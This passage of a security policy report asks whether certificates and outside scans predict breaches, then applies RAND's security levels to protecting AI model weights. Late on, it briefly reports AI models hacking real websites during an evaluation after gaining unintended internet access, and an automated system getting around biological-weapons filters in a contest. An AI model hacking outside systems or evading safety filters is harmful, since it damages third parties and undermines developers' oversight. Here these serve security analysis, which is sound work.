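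| Equifax, ISO 27001 | Unknown | Lapse in patching, if in scope | Traffic inspection off for 19 months | Scope of the certificate |
| PowerSchool, SOC 2 | Unknown | Stolen login to the support portal | Reportedly no second login factor | Whether the SOC 2 report covered the portal |
| SK Telecom, ISMS-P | No | Outside the scope | Plain-text keys; late updates; early warning not followed up | Whether its ISMS certificate covered the network |
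| KT femtocells, ISMS-P | No | Outside the scope | Ten-year credentials; no limits on where connections came from | Why the scope left out the network |
| KT servers, ISMS-P | Unknown | Cannot be classified | Breach not reported; logs deleted | What the intruders took |
| Coupang, ISMS-P | Yes | Lapse: key not replaced after a developer left | Developers' access to live keys, probably missed by assessors | When the access problem began |

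## Patching, exposed systems and other direct measurements

Someone could have checked directly for many of the failures behind these breaches, such as Equifax's unpatched web portal. Insurers, security companies and academics have run such checks on thousands of firms and compared the results with incident records. Their findings indicate which measures are associated with fewer breaches, and therefore what an assessor would have to examine for a certificate to predict breaches.

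### How Woods and Seymour ranked the controls

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 such studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. Each had to use data from real systems facing real attackers, test security controls, procedures or technologies, and measure an outcome that matters to the whole organization, such as an insurance claim. The first condition excluded the test of Cyber Essentials on four model firms. The last excluded purely technical results, such as whether antivirus software recognizes a particular strain of malware.

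The 18 studies yielded 128 variables, which Woods and Seymour couldn't average because the studies measured different outcomes, from insurance claims to infected computers. They grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. For example, one study might find that fast patching halves claims and email filtering cuts them by a tenth, while another might find that fast patching cuts infections by a fifth and filtering barely changes them. The sizes differ, but patching has the larger effect in both. This method ranks controls but doesn't give buyers a number they could use to estimate a supplier's risk.

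Attack surface management came first, ahead of patching speed. It means reducing the number of systems and settings that an attacker can reach and misuse.

### Exposed systems and secure settings

The largest effect for a single control appears in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The company matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims. For each yes-or-no question, it divided the claim rate among firms that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. The highest ratio was 5.58, for tools that automatically enforce secure settings across a firm's systems, which Marsh McLennan classes as "hardening". The next highest was 2.92, for software that manages administrator rights on staff computers.

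The ratio of 5.58 is less certain than it looks because 96 percent of the firms already had the control. In a sample of 1,000 firms, only 40 would lack it. If 2 percent of the other 960 had a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five claims among the 40, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 15.

A control with a high ratio also may not be the best place to spend money, because most firms may already have it. If Marsh McLennan's ratios were entirely causal, getting the 4 percent of firms that didn't enforce secure settings to do so would prevent about 15 percent of all claims. Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week had a lower ratio, 2.19, but only 24 percent of firms did so. On the same assumption, getting the other 76 percent to do so would prevent about 47 percent of claims.

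More recent insurance data support the emphasis on exposed systems. *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports figures from Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders. Firms were three to four times as likely to have an incident if the login page for their virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access to the company network, was open to the internet. The figure was three to eight times for exposed remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from a distance.

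Another insurer, At-Bay, traced 73 percent of the ransomware intrusions with a known entry point to VPNs, up from 38 percent in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Like PECB's list of the largest breaches, this figure lacks a baseline rate from comparable firms, so Coalition's comparison of firms with and without the exposure is better evidence.

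### Patching and unsupported software

In three of the industry studies in the review, patching speed was among the most predictive measures available from an outside scan. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found it the most predictive of its technical variables. In a study by Marsh and BitSight, which sells security ratings, it ranked second to BitSight's overall score, which includes patching speed. It also ranked second in a study by Marsh and SecurityScorecard, a competitor of BitSight.

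Coalition (2023) found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to have a claim. Woods and Seymour report that the highest odds ratio in Coalition's study, 3.69, was for running software that its maker no longer supports. Because claims are rare, this means policyholders running such software were about 3.7 times as likely to have a claim. Unsupported software gets no further patches, so every new flaw stays open, but a firm that still runs it has probably neglected other things too.

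On Marsh McLennan's patching question, aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, but the same target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous, had a ratio of only 1.57. Selection could explain this. More than half of the firms had the one-week target for critical flaws, so it does little to distinguish them. The quarter that also had it for high-severity flaws may be the best-run firms. The question also covered firms' targets rather than their patching speed, and a firm with a one-week target can still take a month to patch.

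### Firm size

A firm's size predicts claims better than most controls do. Gallagher Re found that revenue was the most important predictor. An academic study in the review, which looked at web hosting companies, found that the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse on its network, such as phishing sites. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent.

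In 2025, Coalition's claim rate was 5.72 percent among firms with more than $100 million in revenue, 4.7 times the 1.21 percent rate among firms with less than $25 million (Risk & Insurance, *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*, 2026).

Firm size could explain part of the higher claim rate among firms with an exposed VPN. In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of policyholders are large, 60 percent of large firms and 10 percent of small ones have a VPN login page, and the page has no effect on claims. With Coalition's claim rates, firms with the page would still have about 1.75 times as many claims as firms without it. The reported ratio is three to four, so the exposure probably matters, but by less than that.

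| What the study compared | Ratio of claim or incident rates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic enforcement of secure settings, against having it | 5.58 | Marsh McLennan |
| Revenue above $100 million, against below $25 million | 4.7 | Risk & Insurance |
| Unsupported software, against none | 3.69 | Woods and Seymour |
| Exposed remote desktop software, against none | 3 to 8 | Help Net Security |
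| Exposed VPN login page, against none | 3 to 4 | Help Net Security |
| No one-week target for high-severity patches, against having it | 2.19 | Marsh McLennan |
| No second login factor, against broad use of one | 1.44 | Marsh McLennan |
| One unresolved critical vulnerability, against none | 1.33 | Coalition |

### The puzzle of login protection

Multifactor authentication has the most contradictory results. Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity. It reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22 percent, and by 98.56 percent for accounts with leaked passwords. Yet it was the weakest of the eleven controls that Marsh McLennan tested across whole firms. Firms that required it for remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, or about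 31 percent fewer claims.

Woods and Seymour suggest that firms lose protection when they roll the control out unevenly. They also point out that Marsh's clients may be larger and face more capable attackers.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that stolen logins cause only some claims. In Coalition's 2025 data, attackers used stolen logins to get in in 27 percent of ransomware incidents. If stolen logins caused the same share of all claims and a second factor stopped every one of those, the ratio would be 1 / 0.73, or about 1.37, close to what Marsh McLennan found. The real share is probably higher, since many other claims begin with a hijacked mailbox, so poor implementation could still explain part of the gap.

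Some of the firm-level figures can't be taken at face value. Firms that required a second factor for administrators had slightly more claims than those that did not (a ratio of 0.85). This is probably the same problem that Gandal and colleagues found in the Israeli survey. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows more generally how simple correlations between security and harm produce spurious results.

The opposite error, crediting a control with a benefit it did not cause, is also possible. In another study in the review, 69 percent of ransomware victims with a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without one. A second factor doesn't help a firm restore its data, so the firms that had one were probably better prepared in general.

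### Whether a control is present and how well it works

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. This is a problem for certificates, because an assessor can easily confirm that a firm uses a second login factor, and nearly every firm can now say it does.

Newer figures from the same broker show a similar pattern. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25 percent of laptops and workstations covered by software that detects intruders was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. At that rate, a firm with all its machines covered would be about 27 percent less likely to have a breach than a firm with a quarter covered. Firms whose second login factor resisted phishing were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions.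 Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that second factors have become almost universal, so having one no longer separates safe firms from unsafe ones. According to a claims document on the website of NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, attackers routinely get around weak versions, such as those that accept codes by text message.

Differences of 9 or 10 percent are small, though, and some of Marsh McLennan's yes-or-no answers were associated with much larger ones. Whether a firm has a control at all still matters when many firms lack it.

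Woods and Seymour go further and argue that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. The evidence for this is weaker, because the studies compared firms with and without controls, not firms with and without a legal or contractual duty to have them. The low rate of insurance claims among Cyber Essentials holders is some evidence against their argument, even after a large allowance for selection.

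They object more specifically to rules that require firms to patch everything within a fixed number of days. Only about 5 percent of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so such rules waste effort on the other 95 percent. They prefer public support for firms that patch, such as the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. A standard could combine the two by setting a short deadline for flaws in that catalog and a longer one for the rest. The assessor would then use the past year's patch records, rather than the firm's written policy, to calculate how many days the firm took to patch.

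### What a scan from outside collects

Researchers can take some measurements without the firm's permission. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to forecast incidents from 258 features of an organization's network that anyone could observe. Some were signs of poor management, such as mail servers that would relay messages for strangers or websites whose encryption certificates browsers did not trust. Others came from blacklists of addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing pages or scanned other networks.

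The study first used public registries to work out which internet addresses belonged to which organization. These matches can be badly wrong. When someone defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, the site's address belonged to the hosting company Linode, so the study had to treat Linode's whole network as the victim. Many small firms have no addresses of their own and rent space from hosting companies.

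The next step was to train a random forest on more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014 and a large set of organizations without a reported one. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to an organization's features, such as whether more than a certain number of its addresses are on a spam list. The organization's score is the share of trees that classify it as a victim, and the user picks the score above which to raise a flag. The management data predate the incidents, so this is a real forecast. But about a fifth of the incidents were defaced websites or attacks that flood a site with traffic, not data breaches.

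### How accurate the forecasts are

Liu and colleagues reported that their model flagged 90 percent of future victims (the true positive rate) and mistakenly flagged 10 percent of the others (the false positive rate).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms will be breached in the next year. The model flags 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 that won't be breached. About 16 percent of the 116 flagged firms are breached, so a buyer who drops every flagged supplier will mostly drop safe ones. Of the 884 unflagged firms, two (0.2 percent) are breached.

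A certificate can be scored the same way by flagging the firms without one. If half of the 1,000 firms are certified and are half as likely to be breached as the rest, this flags 67 percent of the future victims and 50 percent of the other firms, which is far less accurate than the scan.

However, the comparison overstates how well the scan predicts breaches. In the example, flagged firms have almost 70 times the breach rate of the others, which is no more believable than HITRUST's figures. The most likely reason for the gap is that the victims and non-victims came from different pools. Reported victims tend to be large organizations in sectors that must report breaches, so a model can score well by identifying that kind of organization, even if it captures little about security.

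In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) crawled each organization's website instead of scanning its network, so they did not have to match network addresses to their owners. They recorded the software behind each site, such as the content management system and its version, and trained a model on incidents from 2022 and 2023. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the model identified 60.5 to 78 percent of victims, depending on the source of the incidents.

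They also measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen victim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim, where guessing gives 50 percent. For one of their two incident databases, a model using only each organization's industry reached 90.7 percent, because the database is full of schools and universities. Adding the website data raised that to 94.9 percent. For the other, a list of ransomware victims, industry alone gave 80.6 percent, and adding the website data raised it to 89.5 percent. The website data help, but much of the accuracy comes from the kinds of organizations likely to appear in each database.

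When Sarabi and colleagues trained the model on one database and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 79 and 85 percent. They avoid the word "forecast" because they crawled the websites after the incidents, when some victims may already have cleaned up. A second test with archived copies from before each incident was less accurate. They attribute this to gaps in the archive, which is plausible because the model did about as badly on live data with the same gaps.

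The scores also need converting to give a firm's real chance of a breach. They matched the actual share of victims in the sample, but 31 percent of the sample were victims, far more than in real life. A score of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, about 2.3 times the average odds in the sample. If the real breach rate is 2 percent a year, a firm with that score has a risk of about 4.4 percent a year.

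### Commercial ratings

Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard sell scores based on similar data, and customers use them to choose suppliers and price insurance. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), BitSight states that companies rated 400 or below on its 250-to-900 scale are five times more likely to have a publicly disclosed breach than those rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard reports that companies it grades F are 13.8 times more likely to have a breach than those it grades A.

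Both figures compare the extremes. If risk changes evenly along BitSight's scale, a fivefold difference over 300 points means a factor of about 1.7 per 100 points. A buyer choosing between suppliers rated 640 and 680 learns very little from the ratings.

A separate study, *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019), also used a vendor's data and linked weaknesses visible from outside an organization to infections inside it. It analyzed 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organizations. Badly configured encryption, unsecured services open to the internet and peer-to-peer file sharing were each associated with more computers controlled by criminals. But Jacobs worked at BitSight, and an infection may not become a breach if the firm cleans up the computer before any data leaves.

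Other kinds of outside data can improve predictions without measuring security. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) added more than 500 facts about each firm, including its customer reviews, to the industry and revenue figures that insurers normally use. The added data improved the model's predictions of which types of incident a firm would have, but its predictions of how many were still poor. Customer reviews can help an insurer set a price, but they can't help a government make firms safer, because better reviews don't prevent breaches.

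### Who produced the evidence

Eleven of the 18 studies come from companies that sell insurance, ratings or security. Microsoft, for example, evaluated its own login protection and would have had little reason to publish a poor result. Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, and Woods also had a post at the University of Edinburgh. They used Coalition's claims report as one of their sources and reported no conflict of interest.

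They argue that the results are reassuring because the measures that did best, careful configuration and prompt patching, are hard to sell. That argument only partly applies to Coalition, which combines its insurance with alerts about risks that customers should fix. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) tells businesses that more security tools aren't making them safer and recommends its own kind of insurance instead. Still, patching ranked near the top in studies by several competing companies, and there are good technical reasons to expect it to matter.

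The ranking also favors what is easy to measure. Few studies covered internal controls, because scans can't detect them and questionnaires depend on honest answers. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) makes the same point about ratings. Only a few of the 18 studies were designed to separate cause from correlation, and none was a randomized trial.

### Certificates and measurements compared

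| | Certificate | Outside scan or rating | Insurer's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | High (up to $117,768 for a CMMC assessment, plus preparation) | Almost none; the firm need not cooperate | Staff time |
| Freshness | Months or years old | Can be days old | Usually once a year |
| Coverage | Internal and external systems, within the scope | Internet-facing systems that the scanner can link to the firm | The whole firm, as far as the respondent knows it |
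| Easiest way to game it | Narrow the scope, pick a lenient assessor or tidy up before the visit | Fix only what the scanner can see | Answer generously |

Gaming does less harm when the measurement is close to what attackers use. A firm that closes its exposed remote desktop service to improve its rating becomes harder to attack. But the model by Sarabi and colleagues predicts a higher risk for sites that use Siteimprove, a web analytics tool, and removing the tool would lower the predicted risk without making the site safer. Ratings companies keep their formulas secret, which makes this kind of gaming harder but also leaves firms unsure what to fix. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* proposes a model that estimates a firm's score after a planned repair without revealing the exact formula. Its estimates are less reliable for low-scoring configurations,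 where firms need them most.

The breaches in the previous section show why scans can't replace assessors. A scan might have found Equifax's unpatched portal, but not SK Telecom's plain-text keys or the signing key that Coupang's developer took. At Larkfield, the invented payroll company, a scan could have found the copied database's login page only if someone knew the cloud account belonged to Larkfield.

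Nobody seems to have tested whether a certificate helps predict breaches once the buyer has the scan. An insurer could find out by comparing certified and uncertified policyholders with the same size, industry and scan results. Coalition's overall claim rate was 1.54 percent in 2025. Detecting a rate half as high among certified policyholders would take about 3,000 policyholders in each group for one year, a small fraction of Coalition's customers.

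## Judging certified security levels for AI developers

ISO 27001 and PCI DSS were not written with AI developers' model weights in mind. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Running a trained model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

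A developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number, so they keep working for whoever has a copy. The thief can also run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies on its own servers. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks apparently came from outsiders who had received a copy with the developer's permission, not from break-ins.

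Weights are harder to protect because developers use them all day. RAND lists five settings where this happens: training, research, internal use, the public service customers reach over the internet, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. Any of these can produce a copy that, like the payroll database at Larkfield, sits outside the main defenses. In the talk *Security*, which the research organization FAR.AI published in 2025, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops.

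### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker that a system should withstand. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum controls experts thought a system would need.

RAND began with 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND assigned each control to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method that the control blocks, then adjusted the lists after more rounds of comments. Eight of the 38 methods seemed infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. Protection against eavesdropping on the signals that computers give off, for example, first appears at SL4.

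| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Example of a control | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login factor | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard | Two |
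| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except those serving customers | Eight |

The SL4 control limits how fast data can leave the hardware, which works because model weights are large. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under six hours. If the hardware limits output to one megabyte a second, copying takes 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

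RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in its class. RAND also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND defines each level by an outcome, but an assessor can only check the list of controls. The claim that those controls produce the outcome rests on expert opinion. RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, and most of their disputes over SL3 were about details. At SL4 and SL5, some experts thought that the SL3 list would already stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so issuing SL4 certificates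 today would mean using a starting point for discussion as a pass mark.

The SL3 list includes the NIST requirements behind CMMC Level 2 and preparation for those of CMMC Level 3. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary US standard for cloud services that the government buys, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top secret information. A developer with a CMMC Level 2 certificate would therefore have met one item on the long SL3 list, and only for the systems the certificate covers.

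### Work on the levels since 2025

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest security level into a standard that developers can build to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI developers, data center operators, chip suppliers and security researchers among the participants. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort with the same goal.

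*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on the measures that take longest to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

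The design centers on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved code can run. Physical limits on outgoing data would stop a thief from taking the weights even if every other defense failed. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

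Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. Current AI chips also fall short of the draft's requirements. They note that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

The draft adapts US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but has the developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the facility. This may be the only workable arrangement until a government takes on the role, but a certificate issued this way amounts to self-assessment, which worked badly for defense contractors.

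*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach beyond weights, with five parallel levels for protecting the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. A person can pass on this knowledge in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data don't help much. The higher levels restrict remote work, travel and communication. A certificate for weight security would not cover the loss of these methods, which a competitor could use to train its own model.

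### Where developers stand in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates to their business customers. OpenAI says its own cover its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. These certificates mainly reassure customers about the data they upload. Their scope may cover the servers that run the models for customers, because customer data passes through them, but it need not include research computers that hold the same model weights. Customers who have the SOC 2 report can check whether its system description covers weight storage, but the public can't see the report.

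Developers rarely claim outright to meet one of RAND's levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published safety policies, some of which refer to security levels. For example, Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. These recommendations are plans for future models and don't describe the security of current systems.

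Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying its own "ASL-3" standard, which includes protection for weights, to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 can be confused with RAND's similarly named SL3, but it also covers measures against misuse by customers. Its security goal, to be well protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, is vaguer than one that names a class of attacker.

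*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading developers at about SL3, which is good enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. This is an outsider's judgment based on published documents. The essay also notes that Anthropic already has some SL4 measures, such as running only approved programs on its systems. Anthropic limits outgoing data too, but through network settings, while SL4 requires hardware limits. Counting advanced measures is a poor way to judge a firm's level, because a firm can have some SL4 controls and still lack basic ones.

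Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is the most detailed public account of one developer's plans. The company wants to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It keeps parts of the roadmap secret, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the grade.

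The dates and scope of the goals have also changed. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, shows that the company postponed the first phase of a project on isolated networks from May to September 2026. Anthropic said it was putting the resources into its list of security improvements first, and that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity but had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In its roadmap, Anthropic also says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. That is a sensible admission, and it is hard to reconcile with any certificate that guarantees an outcome.

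No outside body seems to have published an assessment of any developer against RAND's levels. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust with powers over Anthropic can request an external review of the company's regular risk reports, but had not done so for the August 2026 report. In another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that the company recommends SL4 for the whole industry.

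Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights through a break-in at a leading developer, but there have been other security failures:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.
- In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model. The company also exposed the source code of its Claude Code software by mistake.
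- In April 2026 unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same April incident. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic closed the path the day an outsider tipped it off, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

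None of these failures disproves a claim of SL3, because using a model is not the same as stealing it. But they came from ordinary weaknesses, such as supplier access and bad settings, that SL2 and SL3 are meant to address. Anthropic discloses more than its competitors, so these failures don't show that it is less secure. Greater disclosure also made better-run companies look worse in S&P Global's data.

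### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Unauthorized access to weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so developers need not report other thefts. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights. That change would make the reports much more useful for measuring theft.

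New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How useful these audits are for judging security will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer that promised little could pass while remaining vulnerable to nation-state attackers.

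The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is the closest of the four to a system of levels. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious security breach, such as a theft of model weights, within five days. But each developer sets its own goal, and nobody certifies that the developer has met it.

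None of these laws certifies a security level, but they could provide what certification would need: a published claim, a duty to report incidents and, in Illinois, an independent reviewer.

### How far the evidence on ordinary certificates carries over

The best evidence that ordinary security measures work comes from insurers and mostly concerns criminal attacks. Ransomware gangs make themselves known to their victims, who then file claims. A state that copies an AI developer's model weights has no reason to disclose the theft, and because the copying doesn't disrupt the developer's systems, the firm may never know it has a loss to claim for.

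The same controls may also not work against the attackers that AI developers face. Patching software promptly protects a firm from attackers who use published flaws. RAND expects the attackers at SL4 and SL5 to have many flaws that nobody else knows about, so no patches exist for them. These attackers can also bribe staff or tamper with equipment before delivery. Even if Cyber Essentials halved insurance claims among small British firms, that would be no reason to expect the same certificate to halve an AI developer's risk of theft by an intelligence service.

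The evidence applies much better to SL1 and SL2, because the attackers those levels address are mostly the ones in the insurers' files. It is still somewhat useful at higher levels, because a state will use an unpatched server if it finds one, and RAND's higher levels include all the controls of the lower ones. Failing an ordinary audit therefore counts against any developer, but passing one is evidence of protection only against the weaker attackers.

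Counting thefts at AI developers won't settle the question for a long time. Suppose ten developers hold valuable weights for three years and no theft becomes known. If each has the same chance p of losing its weights in any year, the probability of this clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰

because there are 30 developer-years. This probability falls below 5 percent only when p exceeds 9.5 percent. A risk of about 10 percent a year per developer is therefore still compatible with the record, even though it would mean about one theft a year somewhere in the industry.

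That assumes every theft becomes known. If half stay hidden, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p/2)³⁰, and the highest annual risk compatible with a clean record rises to about 19 percent. If only one in five becomes known, it is nearly 50 percent. If only one in ten does, it is 95 percent, so the clean record rules out almost nothing.

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. But RAND gives reasons to take undetected and undisclosed breaches seriously. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Incidents inside a company can also go unnoticed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites three times, and the company noticed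 only when it went back through its records.

Comparing certified and uncertified developers would take too long to be useful. To detect a fall in the yearly risk of theft from 10 to 5 percent, a study needs about 430 developer-years in each group, which would take 86 years with five certified developers and five uncertified ones. Even showing that the risk is below 1 percent would require about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 30 years for ten developers, assuming every theft is discovered. The developers also share chip suppliers, cloud providers and contractors, so ten firms would give less information than ten independent cases.

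### Attack exercises

Breach counts would take too long to accumulate, so someone has to stage attacks and count the results. In an attack exercise, a hired team tries to steal the model weights and the developer tries to stop it. RAND's SL3 list includes exercises by an elite, well-funded external team with access to designs and code. The SL4 list adds regular automated and manual attempts to get weights out.

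In a useful exercise, the developer might place a dummy file the size of a real model in the same storage as its weights, with the same protection, and give an attacking team several months to get the file to an outside computer. Only a few executives would know about it. Afterward the team would report how far it got, when the defenders first noticed and what they did. Central banks in Britain and the euro area already run similar tests against banks' live systems.

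If the testers take the dummy file, that is strong evidence of weak security, because a developer that can't stop a dozen testers probably wouldn't stop an intelligence service. If they fail, that is weaker evidence of good security, because even after ten independent failed attempts, each attempt's true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent.

That limit applies only to attackers like the testers. Ten people working for three months put in 2.5 person-years. The attacker in the SL5 draft would put in 2,000 person-years over two years and have tools that no private team can buy. An exercise can therefore come fairly close to testing an SL3 claim, but not an SL5 claim.

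One way to narrow the gap is to give the team a head start, such as an employee's login, the network plans or a device already installed inside. The exercise then tests whether the inner layers hold once the outer ones have failed. A developer that claims four independent layers should be able to switch off any one of them and still stop the team from taking the file. This test is demanding but fair, because RAND's SL4 relies on the layers being independent.

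AI may make exercises faster. Anthropic reports that an automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons in a contest to get around its filters against biological weapons misuse. The system took one to two days, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic ran this test itself, and getting around a filter is a different task from breaking into a data center. If similar systems work on networks, a developer could face a new exercise every week instead of every few years.

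A developer could still prepare only for the exercise. It could hire the same testers for a rehearsal, tell staff to be careful during the likely months, postpone risky system changes, or protect the dummy file better than the real weights. It could also negotiate rules that exclude bribery, suppliers and staff homes, the routes a state attacker might prefer. To counter this, a government or insurer could choose the date and a different team each time, and have the team confirm from access logs that the dummy and the real weights were treated the same.

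The rules for such exercises don't exist yet for AI developers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank security projects. Specifications for top-level attack exercises came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells exercises and audits to AI developers, a conflict the paper discloses. This is a reason to discount the ranking a little, but not to doubt that the specifications are missing.

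### Government inspections and other checks

Government inspectors can look for signs of theft that private assessors usually can't. An intelligence agency may know which servers and tools a foreign service uses, and can search a developer's logs for them. It may also learn of a theft by finding the weights on a foreign network. Unlike a list of controls, such a search tests whether a theft has already happened. Government assessors are not necessarily lenient, since most of the defense contractors checked by the Pentagon's own assessors failed.

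Inspections need skilled staff, and governments often lack them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US regimes for industries such as nuclear power and health care. The number of investigators enforcing the health data rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints rose. The department responsible for the chemical plant program had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Inspecting AI developers would be a smaller job, since there are perhaps a dozen of them, but the inspectors would need to understand the systems and hold security clearances.

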